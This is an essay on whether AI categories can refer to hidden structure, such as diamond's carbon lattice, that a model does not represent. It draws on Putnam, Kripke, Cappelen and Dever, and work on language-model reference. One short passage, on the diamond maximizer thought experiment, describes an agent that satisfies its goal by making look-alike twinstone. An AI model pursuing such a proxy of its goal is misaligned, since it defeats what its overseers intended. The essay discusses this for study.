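# Whether AI Concepts Can Refer to Hidden Structure the Model Does Not Represent

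## The question, and a stone-sorting network as a test case

Reference is the relation between a word, thought or other state and what it is about. The word "diamond" refers to a mineral, and people used it correctly for centuries before anyone knew that the mineral was carbon. Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued about what makes a word refer to a substance whose make-up its users do not know. Artificial intelligence provides a new case, because a trained model sorts things into categories by properties it can measure, such as shape or colour, and may not represent the make-up those things share. It is an open question whether such a category can still refer to that make-up. If it can, the model is wrong when it includes something with the same measurable properties but a different make-up.

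In an invented example, engineers train a neural network, a kind of program that learns from examples, to sort stones. For each stone, it receives a photograph and a weight, and it outputs "diamond" or "not diamond". Every stone the engineers label "diamond" during training is a diamond. They teach the network no chemistry, and nothing inside it encodes carbon or crystal lattices. An imaginary mineral, twinstone, contains no carbon but looks just like diamond and weighs the same for its size. (Real imitations are easier to detect. Cubic zirconia, for example, is much denser than diamond, so a network that receives weights could learn to tell them apart.) In a place where twinstone is common and diamond is unknown, another team trains a network of the same design, and every stone this team labels "diamond" is twinstone. Their photographs match the first team's pixel for pixel, and the two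 trained networks are identical.

Someone then shows the same twinstone to the diamond-trained network and the twinstone-trained network, and both output "diamond". Which of the networks, if any, has made a mistake?

### What is inside the network

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes on the resulting number. Engineers call the adjustable numbers weights or parameters; "parameters" is clearer here because stones also have weights. The parameters start out random, so the network's first answers are guesses. The training program compares each answer with the label and measures the error as a single number. It then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, and moves the parameter slightly in that direction.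 After many thousands of rounds, the answers mostly match the labels, and the engineers freeze the parameters. Training uses only pixels, grams and labels, not the stones themselves. Two teams with identical pixels, grams and labels can end up with exactly the same parameters if they start from the same random numbers and use the examples in the same order.

A network's activations are the numbers its units pass on while it processes a particular stone. Unlike the parameters, they change from one stone to the next. A layer of a thousand units produces a list of a thousand activations, which is also a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what models do from their internal workings, look for directions in that space that correspond to something recognisable. They call such a direction, or sometimes a single unit, a feature. If *a* is the list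 of activations for a stone and *v* is the direction, the strength of the feature on that stone is the sum *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … over all the units. If a direction scores high on diamonds and low on other stones, researchers would very likely label it the "diamond feature".

### Twin Earth

The two networks are a machine version of a story that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1975. A planet called Twin Earth duplicates Earth and its people, except that the liquid in its lakes is a compound with a complicated formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ tastes like water, quenches thirst and falls as rain, and English speakers on Twin Earth call it "water". Putnam set the story in 1750, before chemists on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar, on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth have the same thoughts and feelings about what each calls "water".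 Putnam concluded that Oscar's word nevertheless applied to H₂O and his double's word to XYZ, in 1750 just as much as in 1950.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points out that human bodies consist largely of water, so Oscar's double cannot be an exact copy of him. Putnam's other examples, such as a planet where aluminium and molybdenum have changed places, avoid this problem. So do the stone networks, which contain no diamond and can be duplicated exactly by copying a file. The encyclopedia adds that XYZ need not match water in every observable respect, so long as neither Oscar has observed a difference. Likewise, twinstone need not match diamond in every test. A jeweller with a heat-conduction tester might tell them apart, but the network receives only the photograph and the weight.

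Putnam used "hidden structure" to mean what a thing ultimately consists of and how the parts combine to produce its surface characteristics. The hidden structure of water is H₂O, that of a lemon is its genetic code, and that of tuberculosis is the cause of the disease. On Putnam's account, when Archimedes called a piece of metal gold, he was claiming that it had the same hidden structure as ordinary local gold, and he could be wrong about that without knowing what the structure was. Putnam allowed that some words cover things that share no single hidden structure. Some diseases turn out to share only a cluster of symptoms, and "jade" covers two minerals. The hidden structure of diamond is a lattice in which each carbon atom bonds to four others. The thought experiment *diamond maximizer*, from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, measures an amount of diamond by counting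 carbon atoms bonded in this way.

The referent of a category is the thing, kind or property that the category is about, and it is the standard for whether the category is applied correctly. If Putnam was right, the referent of Oscar's word is H₂O. Externalism is the view that facts outside a system help to determine what its states refer to, though an externalist can allow that internal states determine much of it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* illustrates this with Donald Davidson's example of sunburn. Skin damage is sunburn only if the sun caused it, so two patches of skin could be in the same condition even though only one is sunburnt. The burn is on the skin, but its cause determines what kind of burn it is, and externalists think something similar is true of thoughts.

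Internalism, the opposing view, is that a system's internal states fix the content that matters for explaining it, where content is what a state represents about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* distinguishes narrow from wide content using a subject's intrinsic properties, which do not depend on its surroundings. A penny's shape, for example, is intrinsic because it does not depend on whose pocket the penny is in. Content is narrow if it can't differ without some difference in intrinsic properties, and otherwise it is wide. The two stone networks are identical inside, so any content they must share as a result is narrow, and any content that could differ between them is wide.

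Applied to the stones, Putnam's view implies that the diamond-trained network errs about twinstone, while the twinstone-trained network does not, though it would err about a real diamond. If internal states determine reference instead, both networks must have the same referent, and if that is "any stone with this look and weight", neither has made a mistake. If the output word has the meaning its human users gave it, the answer depends on who wrote the labels. If the twinstone team took the word from people who mine diamonds, its network has been wrong about every stone it called a diamond. It may also be that nothing determines what the networks refer to, in which case there is no fact about whether they err until someone stipulates a standard.

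Not all philosophers accept Putnam's verdict on Oscar either. Some object to basing a theory of the mind on intuitions about imaginary planets, since those intuitions may vary between cultures. *'Water' and 'Water'*, a 2025 article, objects more narrowly that the argument works only if Oscar and his double utter the *same* word. If they utter different words that sound alike, it is no surprise that the meanings differ, and the difference shows nothing about whether meaning depends on the environment. The article does not claim that externalism is false. Its objection seems weaker against the stone networks, because that case compares internal states, which are set up to be the same in both machines.

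### Responding, using, referring

Putnam was writing about words, and other philosophers soon extended his argument to thoughts. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) extends it to AI, arguing that if externalism is correct, what a system's states are about probably depends on its environment as well as its computations. To see what that would involve for a category in a model, it helps to separate three questions that people often confuse.

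We can ask three questions about a category. The first is what it responds to. Chalmers calls this the "upstream" side, the things in the world that bring a state about. Both stone networks respond to the same photographs and weights. The second is what the category is used for, which is the downstream side, the processing and behaviour that the state brings about. The same network's output of "diamond" might open a chute to the safe in a jeweller's shop, or send the stone to be made into a drill tip in a tool factory. The third is what the category refers to, which is the question about twinstone.

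Knowing what a category responds to usually leaves several candidates for what it refers to. Some cells in the visual cortex fire when a bright patch lies next to a dark one. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a cell's firing correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects and with a small element of visual texture, and that correlation alone gives no reason to choose among them. Correlation doesn't identify mistakes either. The paper gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who at first reaches left for things on the right. The person's visual states depend on the scene as reliably as anyone else's, so they carry as much information about it, yet most people would want to say that these states misrepresent the scene.

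None of this shows that reference is more than response and use. Chalmers reports that most theories of mental content appeal to the information a state carries, to its use, or to both, and one of those theories may be right. But it would need to be supported by arguments as a theory of reference. Someone who finds out which stones trigger the "diamond" output has measured what the category responds to, but still needs one of those theories to conclude what it refers to.

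### Two ways for hidden structure to go unrepresented

The stone example includes the stipulation that nothing in the network encodes carbon, but whether this holds depends on what "represent" means. Baker and colleagues describe a loose usage, fairly common in machine learning, on which an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on. The diamond-trained network does represent carbon in this sense, because where every stone with the right look and weight is a diamond, the state behind the "diamond" output varies with the presence of a carbon lattice. In twinstone country, an identical state varies with the presence of twinstone. On a stricter usage, which suits the example better, a system represents something when it has an internal state that carries information about that thing and uses the state as standing for it. Even then, an externalist may hold that the "diamond"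 state itself stands for the lattice. But the network certainly has no *further* state, for carbon or bonds or lattices, from which it infers that a stone is a diamond.

A model can have no state for the hidden structure, as in that case, or it can have one that it doesn't use to compute the category. Suppose the engineers give the network a second task, predicting from a chemical sensor whether a stone contains carbon. The network may then have a carbon state that it uses for this task, while still computing "diamond" from look and weight alone. Baker and colleagues also allow for states that no part of the system reads, even though they hold relevant information in a form that other parts could easily read.

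The two situations call for different evidence. To show that a model has no carbon state, researchers have to search its activations and find none, but a failed search may only mean that they looked in the wrong place. To show that a carbon state plays no part in "diamond", they can change that state and watch whether the output changes. The philosophical question also differs slightly. If no carbon state exists, something other than the network's own information about chemistry has to tie the category to carbon. If one exists but is unused, the network has the means to tell a diamond from a twinstone, and labeling a twinstone "diamond" looks more like an ordinary oversight.

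### What turns on the answer

Suppose the diamond-trained network is tested on 1,000 stones, 50 of them twinstones, and it calls all 50 "diamond" and gets the rest right. If its category refers to the carbon lattice, it has made 50 mistakes and scores 95 per cent. If the category refers to anything with that look and weight, it has made none. The network's behaviour is the same either way. A jeweller who paid for diamonds has a complaint in both cases, and can decide to score the network by chemistry. That score determines whether the network serves the jeweller, but not whether it misapplied a category that referred to diamond or correctly applied one that referred to anything with that look and weight.

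The difference would matter more in a machine that acts on its categories. *diamond maximizer* concerns an agent whose only goal is to create as much diamond as possible, and its point is that nobody knows how to specify such an agent, even with unlimited computing power. An agent whose category "diamond" referred to look and weight could make large amounts of twinstone instead and still achieve its goal.

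Interpretability researchers face the same question when they label a model's features. Chalmers discusses a feature in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that is activated by text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model talked obsessively about the bridge, so the label seemed obvious. But other bridges can activate the feature too. Perhaps it refers to the Golden Gate Bridge and misfires on the others, or perhaps it is about something broader and the label is false. A list of the inputs that activate it is compatible with both. More inputs might help with the bridges, which look different from one another, but they cannot help with the stones, because a diamond and a twinstone of the same cut produce the same activations.

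If externalism is right, the matching features in the two stone networks may need different labels, and examining the networks alone could not show which label belongs to which. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which applies the philosopher Saul Kripke's externalist account of names to AI systems, concludes that how a network computes with a symbol does not determine what the symbol refers to. It is much less settled what does determine reference, and *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that reference seems to require more than a bare historical link between a model's output and some human use. Chalmers suggests that interpreters could consider facts about the environment, limit themselves to narrow content, or use descriptions, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". The description "the clear, hard stone common around here" would work as a label for the feature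 in both stone networks, but it would leave undecided whether "diamond feature" is true of both, one, or neither.

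## The view that training examples fix what a category refers to

If the matching features of two identical networks can need different labels, something outside the networks must explain the difference. According to the causal theory of reference, the difference comes from the samples people used when they introduced a term. Kripke and Putnam developed the theory independently around 1970 to explain how people can name a substance without knowing what it is.

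In Putnam's version, someone points at a glass of liquid and says "this is water". The speaker assumes that the glass holds the same liquid as most of what people nearby call "water". If the glass holds gin, the definition no longer holds. Otherwise the word applies to anything, anywhere, that is the same liquid as the sample. Putnam counts two samples as the same liquid if they share their important physical properties, and scientists may take a long time to find out whether they do.

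Kripke described how a name then spreads. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and someone at the far end of the chain can refer to that person while knowing almost nothing about them. Each new user has to intend to use the name for the same thing. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) explains that, on later versions of the theory, further "groundings" probably follow the first naming, as speakers apply the word to more samples.

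A network doesn't point at anything or intend to follow anyone's usage, so the theory fits the stone networks less easily than it seems to. Under the theory, the training stones are the samples, and because they were all diamonds, the category refers to whatever is the same mineral as they are.

### Training in place of naming

In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever try to close this gap. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that a bank uses to decide on loans. It receives a long list of numbers about an applicant and outputs the probability that the applicant is a high risk. Cappelen and Dever ask what makes the output about high risk. SmartCredit has never pointed at a risky borrower or described one. It also can't inherit the meaning from its programmers in the way Kripke describes, because it doesn't intend to use a term as they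 do.

Their remedy, "anthropocentric abstraction", is to take a theory of how humans refer, remove the parts that depend on human peculiarities, and keep the structure that makes reference possible. If they remove too little, the theory still applies only to humans, but if they remove too much, they are left with the claim that content depends on some relation to the environment, which is too vague to be useful.

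Cappelen and Dever keep Kripke's idea of anchoring, the event or process that first ties a term to a thing. In SmartCredit's case, the anchoring happens through training. Programmers label past cases "high risk" or "low risk", and a scoring function measures how well the network's answers match the labels. They propose that after some indefinite number of rounds of adjustment, the output expresses high risk, because that is the property the programmers trained it against. Because training uses thousands of labelled cases, it resembles repeated groundings more than a christening.

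This argument is openly conditional. Cappelen and Dever assume that Kripke's picture is right for humans and that SmartCredit does detect high risk, and then look in its history for something that could serve as a naming. Someone who doubts that a network refers to anything will want a reason to think that the intention they removed from Kripke's picture is peculiar to human reference. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* raises the more general question of whether reference requires the human kind of involvement with the world or can be achieved in other ways.

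### Which property the training picks out

"The property the programmers trained it against" can mean at least two things: the property that the cases with a given label in fact share, or the property that the labeller intended to mark. These properties differ when the labels contain mistakes. Cappelen and Dever imagine a programmer, Pat, who labels thousands of old loans by whether the borrower defaulted, and wrongly marks three people, A, B and C, as high risk. They count every defaulter as high risk and everyone else as low risk, though a risky borrower may repay. Pat intended to mark high risk, but the cases with that label share the odd property of being high risk or being one of A, B and C.

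Putnam's wording avoids this result. On his account, the term applies to whatever is the same kind as *most* of the samples, so three errors in thousands don't change what it refers to. The drawback is that more properties now qualify, because a property only has to be shared by most of the samples, not all of them.

Invented cases raise a different problem. Suppose Pat runs short of real borrowers and uses her knowledge of finance to make some up. There is no fact about whether a fictional person would have defaulted, so these cases share only Pat's belief that such a person would be high risk. Engineers who trained a stone sorter on computer-drawn diamonds would face the same problem. A drawing has no carbon lattice, so if the category refers to diamond, it does so because the engineers intended it to.

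Even real, correctly labelled examples also have their label in common. As Cappelen and Dever first describe SmartCredit, it is trained on scores that human credit assessors gave to past applicants. On the shared-property version, nothing yet favours the reading "high risk" over "someone an assessor would call high risk". For the stone sorter, the rival reading is "a stone these engineers would call a diamond". On that reading, the sorter makes no mistake when it calls a twinstone a diamond, if the twinstone would also have fooled the engineers.

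The scoring function is another choice. SmartCredit outputs probabilities, so the training program can't simply count right and wrong answers. One common measure is the Brier score, where *L* is the probability the network gives to "high risk", *A* is 1 if the label is "high risk" and 0 if it is "low risk", and *n* is the number of cases:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*L*ᵢ − *A*ᵢ)²

Another is log loss:

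Log loss = −(1/*n*) Σ [*A*ᵢ log *L*ᵢ + (1 − *A*ᵢ) log(1 − *L*ᵢ)]

Lower is better on both. Suppose an applicant is high risk, but the network gives that a probability of only 0.01 or 0.001.

| Probability given to "high risk" | Brier score by the formula | Brier score as printed in the book | Log loss (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 1.9602 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.998001 | 1.996002 | 3 |

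The printed Brier values are twice what the formula gives, because the worked example also adds the squared error on "low risk", to which the network gave 0.99 or 0.999 when the right answer was 0. This two-class version of the score is legitimate, with a maximum of 2 instead of 1, but it doesn't match the formula. The comparison still holds, because in either version the second answer's Brier score is less than 2 per cent higher than the first's, while its log loss is higher by half. Log loss therefore penalises confident mistakes much more heavily.

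Cappelen and Dever think the choice of scoring measure could affect what the output refers to. In their example, SmartCredit is often confidently wrong about people who speculate in bitcoin. They suppose that the output means "high risk" if a theory ties reference to the Brier score, and "bitcoin speculator, or high-risk person who isn't one" if it ties reference to log loss. They don't derive this difference, and it is hard to see how it would follow. On their formulation, the referent is the simplest property that scores well against the labels, and if the labels are correct, high risk itself scores perfectly on both measures. The same prediction also gets the best average score on both measures. If 30 of 100 similar applicants are high risk, that prediction is a probability of 0.3. The two measures therefore lead to different networks only when a network is too limited to match the frequencies.

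### Reference that depends on the user

To decide between versions of their theory, Cappelen and Dever ask what people want from a theory of reference, starting from a proposal by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. In his example, Alex believes that faces reveal character. He looks at Bea and concludes that she has three traits, none of which she has. Ceres, who lives in New Zealand, has all three. If interpreters tried to make as many of Alex's beliefs true as possible, they would have to say that his "she" refers to Ceres. But Alex knows nothing about Ceres, and he does know that Bea is in front of him. Williamson holds that the correct theory of reference maximises what the speaker *knows*, so "she" refers to Bea.

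For AI systems, Cappelen and Dever instead hold that the right theory maximises the interpreters' knowledge, because people attribute content to these systems in order to learn from them. Reference therefore depends on the interpreters' situation. For example, a bank that never lends to bitcoin speculators needs SmartCredit only for its other applicants, such as Lucie. If the output means "high risk", the bank can know that it should refuse her. If it means "speculator or high risk", the bank has no good reason to refuse her, so the first reading gives it more of the knowledge it needs. A bank without that policy also uses the verdicts on speculators, many of which are false on the first reading and true on the second. The output of the same program, with the same training history, could therefore refer to different properties at the two banks.

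The principle could undermine the verdict about the stones that it was meant to support. As long as there are no twinstones around, a jeweller learns more from the output if it means "diamond" than if it means "stone with this look and weight". Once twinstones are common, many of the outputs are false if they mean "diamond", and even the true ones may not give the jeweller knowledge, since they could so easily have been false. They remain true if they mean "stone with this look and weight". The principle might then favour this second reading just when the network starts accepting twinstones, and accepting them would no longer be a mistake because the category's referent would have changed.

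A defender can answer that the jeweller already has the photograph and the weight, so learns nothing from an output that only repeats them. That seems right to me for this jeweller, but a maker of stage jewellery might want only a quick check of appearance. Cappelen and Dever accept that "maximise" does not settle such cases. In another of their examples, a system trained on economic data from the whole United States comes to rely mainly on data from California. Whether its reports are about the country or the state depends partly on whether users prefer precise or general knowledge.

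### One sample, many kinds

The causal theory has an older difficulty, which philosophers call the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". A training stone is a diamond, but it is also a piece of carbon, a gemstone and an expensive object, and the difficulty is explaining what makes it a sample of diamond rather than of one of these other categories. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, quoted in Reinikainen's *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms* (2024), used the example of an echidna, which is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate. Someone who points at an echidna and names "this kind of thing" has named all of these kinds or none in particular.

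Devitt and Sterelny proposed a hybrid solution, in which the person who introduces the word must also have in mind some true description, such as "animal species", that rules out the other candidates. Reinikainen objects that "animal species" must have got its own reference somehow, and if that took a further description, the explanation never ends. Children also learn "dog" before "animal", which suggests that people can name a kind before they can say what sort of kind it is.

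Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, uses the problem to argue that computers can't give their symbols meaning through causal links. The word "gold" has causal links to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as to the metal, and he argues that only a speaker's desire to refer to the metal can make the link to the metal the relevant one. Computers, he says, have no desires. If he is right, a network can't anchor its own categories, but his argument leaves open whether its engineers can have the desire on its behalf, as the intention version of anchoring requires. The engineers were thinking of a mineral, which excludes "costly thing" as the referent. But then the referent depends on human minds as well as on the network's training.

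Other philosophers have looked for a purely causal answer. Max Deutsch compares naming to a glass beaker that breaks when someone pours hot acid into it, where the acid's heat broke the glass and its acidity did not. Similarly, when Adam meets a strange animal and names it "elephant", its being an elephant caused the naming and its being loud did not. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, tests this by asking whether the effect would still have happened without the property. Loudness fails the test, but too many other things pass. The beaker also broke because the glass was thin, and Adam's naming also depended on his own intentions. This is a problem for naming because a word needs one referent, while a breakage can have several causes.

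The same test gives an unstable answer for the stones, because a diamond's lattice made a difference to the training only in comparison with some alternatives. If a particular diamond had been a glass bead, the training would have gone differently. If it had been a twinstone, the result would depend on how the engineers labelled the stones. If they tested how well each stone conducts heat before labelling it, they might have given it another label. If they judged by eye, the photograph, the weight and the label would all have been the same, and so would the trained network.

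Reinikainen has a better way to single out one property. He argues that a word introduced by pointing refers to the kind with a "super-explanatory" property, one that explains most of the kind's other properties and why they occur together, because the visible properties that prompted the speaker all trace back to it. The molecular structure of water, for example, explains its freezing point, its boiling point and its power as a solvent, and none of these explains the structure. This gives the right sort of answer for the stones, since the lattice explains a diamond's hardness, clarity and density, and helps to explain its price. Being made of carbon explains much less, since graphite is carbon too. This holds even if nobody has represented the lattice. But Reinikainen claims this only for some terms, mainly those for observable natural kinds such as water, gold or cats. "High risk" doesn't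 obviously have any such property behind it, since people default for different reasons, such as losing a job, falling ill or gambling. SmartCredit's anchoring would still need Pat's intention.

### When the samples are mixed

The super-explanatory answer also needs the samples to have one hidden structure. Samples of jade have two, since jadeite is a compound of sodium and aluminium, while nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron, although both have the same texture. Putnam said that if H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water. By the same reasoning, if 3 of 5,000 stones labelled "diamond" were twinstones, the category would refer to diamond and three labels would be wrong. If 2,500 were twinstones, there would be two kinds of "diamond", and the network would be right about both. McDowell reports in *Externalism without Essentialism* that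 Kripke considered a similar split among the first samples of gold and thought people might have spoken of two kinds of gold or given up the word. If 1,500 stones were twinstones, the rule about "most" of the samples would still select diamond, but it is less clear that 1,500 stones labelled in the same way would all be mislabelled.

Some philosophers doubt that hidden structure determines a thing's kind, even when the samples are uniform. John Dupré, whom Putnam later cited with approval, holds that biological kinds overlap and depend on the interests of those who classify. Putnam later rejected the idea that water is H₂O in every possible world. He said that people would also call a substance "water" if it had similar properties but its molecules had twenty hydrogen and ten oxygen atoms. McDowell argues that, given these concessions, Putnam can no longer defend his verdict on Twin Earth,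 because he lacks a single notion of "same substance" that applies regardless of theory and interest.

A diamond made entirely of carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon, has the usual lattice but weighs about 8 per cent more for its size. A jeweller would call it a diamond, while a physicist measuring isotopes might put it in a separate class. The training samples may not determine which of them is right. Twinstone is an easier case because it contains no carbon, so scientists would separate it from diamond for almost any purpose.

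### Features that nobody labelled

The anchoring described so far relies on labels, which a network's internal features don't have. Cappelen and Dever leave internal states for later work, but they use an idea that might extend to those states. The philosopher Gareth Evans held that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information people associate with it, even if some of that information is false. In his example, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and years later the villagers mistake a newcomer for him. At first, most of what they believe about "Turnip" comes from the man who left. As they see more of the newcomer, he becomes the main source of their beliefs, and the name eventually refers to the newcomer. Cappelen and Dever suggest that SmartCredit's output is about Lucie because she is the dominant source of the data in her file.

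A feature could have a dominant source too. If most of the pictures and text that shaped the Golden Gate Bridge feature came from that bridge, the feature would refer to it, and activating on other bridges would be an error. In the diamond-trained network, a feature that is active mainly on diamonds would refer to diamond. But Evans was explaining how a name refers to an individual, such as Lucie or Turnip. Moving from thousands of individual stones to a kind brings back the qua problem, and here there is no labeller to say which kind was meant. The sources of a feature that responds to sparkle include the lamp and the gem-cutter as well as the mineral. Cappelen and Dever also doubt that dominance is independent of interpreters' interests.

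The problem is harder for models that learn only to predict their data. Suppose the engineers throw away the labels and train a network to predict a stone's weight from its photograph. The score compares each answer with the stone's measured weight, so training anchors the output to weight. The network may also develop a feature that separates diamonds from other stones, but training never checks that feature against which stones are diamonds. Likewise, a language model in its first stage of training is scored on how well it predicts the next word, so Cappelen and Dever's formula, taken literally, would make its outputs about next words.

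*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but argues that intentions still help to determine reference. People can intend to refer to something without knowing its nature, so externalism gives no reason to ignore their intentions. On that view, the diamond feature in the weight predictor refers to nothing, since nobody intended it to. The feature has a better chance of referring to diamond on Reinikainen's approach. The lattice explains why stones that look like this have the weight they do, and therefore why the feature was useful for prediction. This would be enough to favour diamond over "costly thing" if the feature refers at all. But Reinikainen's argument is about words that speakers introduce, and a further argument is needed to show that a direction in a network's activations can refer to anything.

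### The two stone networks, and their copies

On the causal theory, then, only the diamond-trained network is wrong about the twinstone. The intention version and the shared-property version agree about that network, provided "same kind" means "same mineral", because its training stones were diamonds and its engineers meant to mark diamonds. The two versions can disagree about the twinstone-trained network. If its team took the word from diamond miners and meant to mark the miners' mineral, the network's category refers to diamond on the intention version, but to twinstone on the shared-property version, regardless of what the team meant.

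Suppose someone emails the diamond-trained network to twinstone country. Cappelen and Dever describe a similar case, in which a network trained on photographs of ducks in Oslo is sent to a computer in Austin. They ask whether the copy belongs to the same chain of reference. If it does, the emailed network still refers to diamond, even if it is stored on the same disk as an identical network that was trained on twinstone and refers to twinstone. This is strange but not absurd, since two rings can be exactly alike even though only one of them belonged to somebody's grandmother. Cappelen and Dever make a related comparison with money, because studying the atoms in a coin would not reveal its value.

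Retraining is harder to judge. Suppose the new owners continue to train the copy on twinstones labelled "diamond". Its answers already match the labels, so its parameters hardly change, but after enough rounds most of the stones it has been trained on are twinstones. If the first anchoring is permanent, it still refers to diamond, but if the dominant source fixes reference, the referent has shifted, as it did with Turnip, even though the network has hardly changed. In one of Cappelen and Dever's cases, another program adjusts a recogniser of Pacific black ducks to detect eider ducks, using only a description of an eider's colouring. In another, a cancer detector keeps revising its categories after training. It might become better than doctors at finding cancer, settle on a more useful medical category, or drift into tracking something of no medical interest. They ask whether its outputs would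 still be about cancer in each case, and find it plausible that many such questions have no answer until speakers decide how to interpret these systems. If that is true of the emailed stone sorter, its training history does not determine whether it is wrong about the first twinstone it classifies.

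## The view that language models inherit reference from human speakers

The stone networks' categories could get their referents only from stones, through photographs and weights. A language model learns from text written by people who were already referring to something when they used words like "water" or "diamond". If the model can inherit the reference of those words, as one speaker does from another, it doesn't need its own samples of water or diamond to refer to them.

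People borrow words in this way all the time. Putnam's example was a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech. If she points at an elm and says "this is a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" applies to beeches and not to elms, even though nothing she knows separates the two. This is partly because earlier speakers used the word for beeches, and partly because she defers to experts, using the word for whatever tree they use it for. Similarly, a child who has never heard of hydrogen refers to H₂O when she says "water". She learned the word from her parents, who learned it from theirs, and so on back to people who used it for the liquid in their rivers, which was H₂O whether or not anyone knew it.

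### Luke, the ants and the model

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to language models. They imagine Luke, a logic student who first hears of the mathematician Peano from a one-sentence article, which states that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts the claim to a friend, but it was Gödel who proved this. Although Luke's one substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, his text makes a false statement about Peano, not a true one about Gödel. If ants crawling through sand happened to trace the same sentence, they would not have said anything about anybody. Luke's words, unlike the ants' marks, refer to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

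A model trained on the same article might generate the same sentence. Sceptics argue that the model's words can't refer, because it receives only strings of symbols, whose form doesn't determine what they are about. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that these strings have a "natural history", since people produced them while referring to things. The model has no access to that history, but Luke doesn't either, and he would trace the name "Peano" back to the wrong man.

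This removes one argument against reference without proving that models' words refer. It remains open whether a model belongs to the community of speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen think it appears to, since chatbots converse in fairly ordinary ways. They also imagine Izzy, who has been isolated from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only contact with the world is a screen of text. If Izzy learned to write sensible messages, most people would presumably accept that his "Peano" referred to Peano. This suggests that someone with access only to text can still refer to things. But Izzy is a human who wants to get out of the chamber, so anyone who thinks models lack wants and intentions can accept that Izzy's words refer and still deny that models' words do.

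### Training in place of an intention

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that language models have no intentions or other mental states, and asks why Kripke required anyone who borrows a name to intend to keep its reference.

Koch's answer treats the moment of borrowing a name separately from later uses. People mostly say names automatically, so later uses require only that the speaker doesn't decide to use the name differently. A model without intentions meets that condition trivially. At the moment of borrowing, something has to ensure that the new use continues the old one. Koch argues that a language model's design fills the role that an intention fills in people, because engineers build the model to pick up words from its training text and go on using them in the same way. He adds that this is a contingent fact about current models, since engineers could train a system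 to depart from human usage.

The argument covers proper names and natural kind terms such as "water", "gold" and "tiger". Koch extends it to paradigm terms, which apply to whatever is of the same type as certain samples, as "water" does on Putnam's account. "Money" may work similarly, even though money isn't defined by a chemical structure. The argument clearly covers "diamond".

The difficulty is in the phrase "in the same way". Training rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text, so it directly preserves a pattern of use. Continuing that pattern plausibly continues the reference when everyone in the training text uses a name for one person. But if some writers use "Napoleon" for the emperor and others use it for their pets, training preserves both uses, and something else has to determine which one a particular output continues.

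### Why water and not oxygen?

A word's natural history may not explain what it refers to, even for human words. Ostertag argues this in *Language Models and Externalism*, using a theory of explanation on which every "why" question contains an implicit contrast. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to cite something that made the difference. His example is paresis, a late complication that develops in about one in ten people with untreated syphilis and in nobody else. If John has paresis while José and Maryan don't, and only John had syphilis, then his syphilis explains why he has paresis and they don't, even though most people with syphilis never develop it.

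Ostertag then asks why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ. The natural history explains this, because people on Earth used the word around H₂O and never around XYZ. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Oxygen was present wherever people used the word around H₂O, so the chain leads back to both.

He tries to repair the answer by appealing to experts. Perhaps ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who in scientific work use "water" only for pure samples of H₂O. But chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water, so speakers would have to defer to some of the chemists' uses and ignore others. Natural history doesn't explain how speakers do this. Chemists also disagree among themselves. A chemist who wants a warm water bath accepts the usual mixture of isotopes, while one running an isotope-sensitive experiment may not.

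An externalist could object that a good explanation of why "water" refers to H₂O needn't also explain why it doesn't refer to every alternative someone thinks of. Ostertag replies that once everyone knows the word's history also involves oxygen, citing that history no longer explains anything.

This is close to the qua problem about the echidna, and the paradigm-term formula suggests an answer to the oxygen version. If "water" applies to whatever is the same *liquid* as the samples, it doesn't apply to oxygen, because the oxygen bound up in a glass of water is not itself a liquid. But "liquid" is in the formula because speakers meant the word for a liquid, so natural history alone doesn't determine what the word refers to. That is a real problem for anyone who claims it does, but a smaller one for the idea of inheritance, since a child who learns "water" doesn't have to rule out oxygen again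 if earlier speakers have already done so.

On Kripke's account, a speaker who borrows a word must intend to preserve its reference. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models had such intentions, or if borrowing a word didn't require deference. He doubts that either condition holds.

### Whether a borrower has to intend anything

Mandelkern and Linzen allow that borrowing a word's reference may require a minimal, implicit intention to use the word as the community does. Children seem to have this intention long before they can talk about reference. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models could have it too, and warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

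*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* explains what such an implicit intention would involve. When Lucy, the paper's counterpart to Luke, reads about Peano, she acquires a concept that she can combine with others in thought, and that concept explains her later uses of the name. If she then named a pet "Peano", she would need a second concept. The concept that produced a given remark would determine whether she meant the mathematician or the pet.

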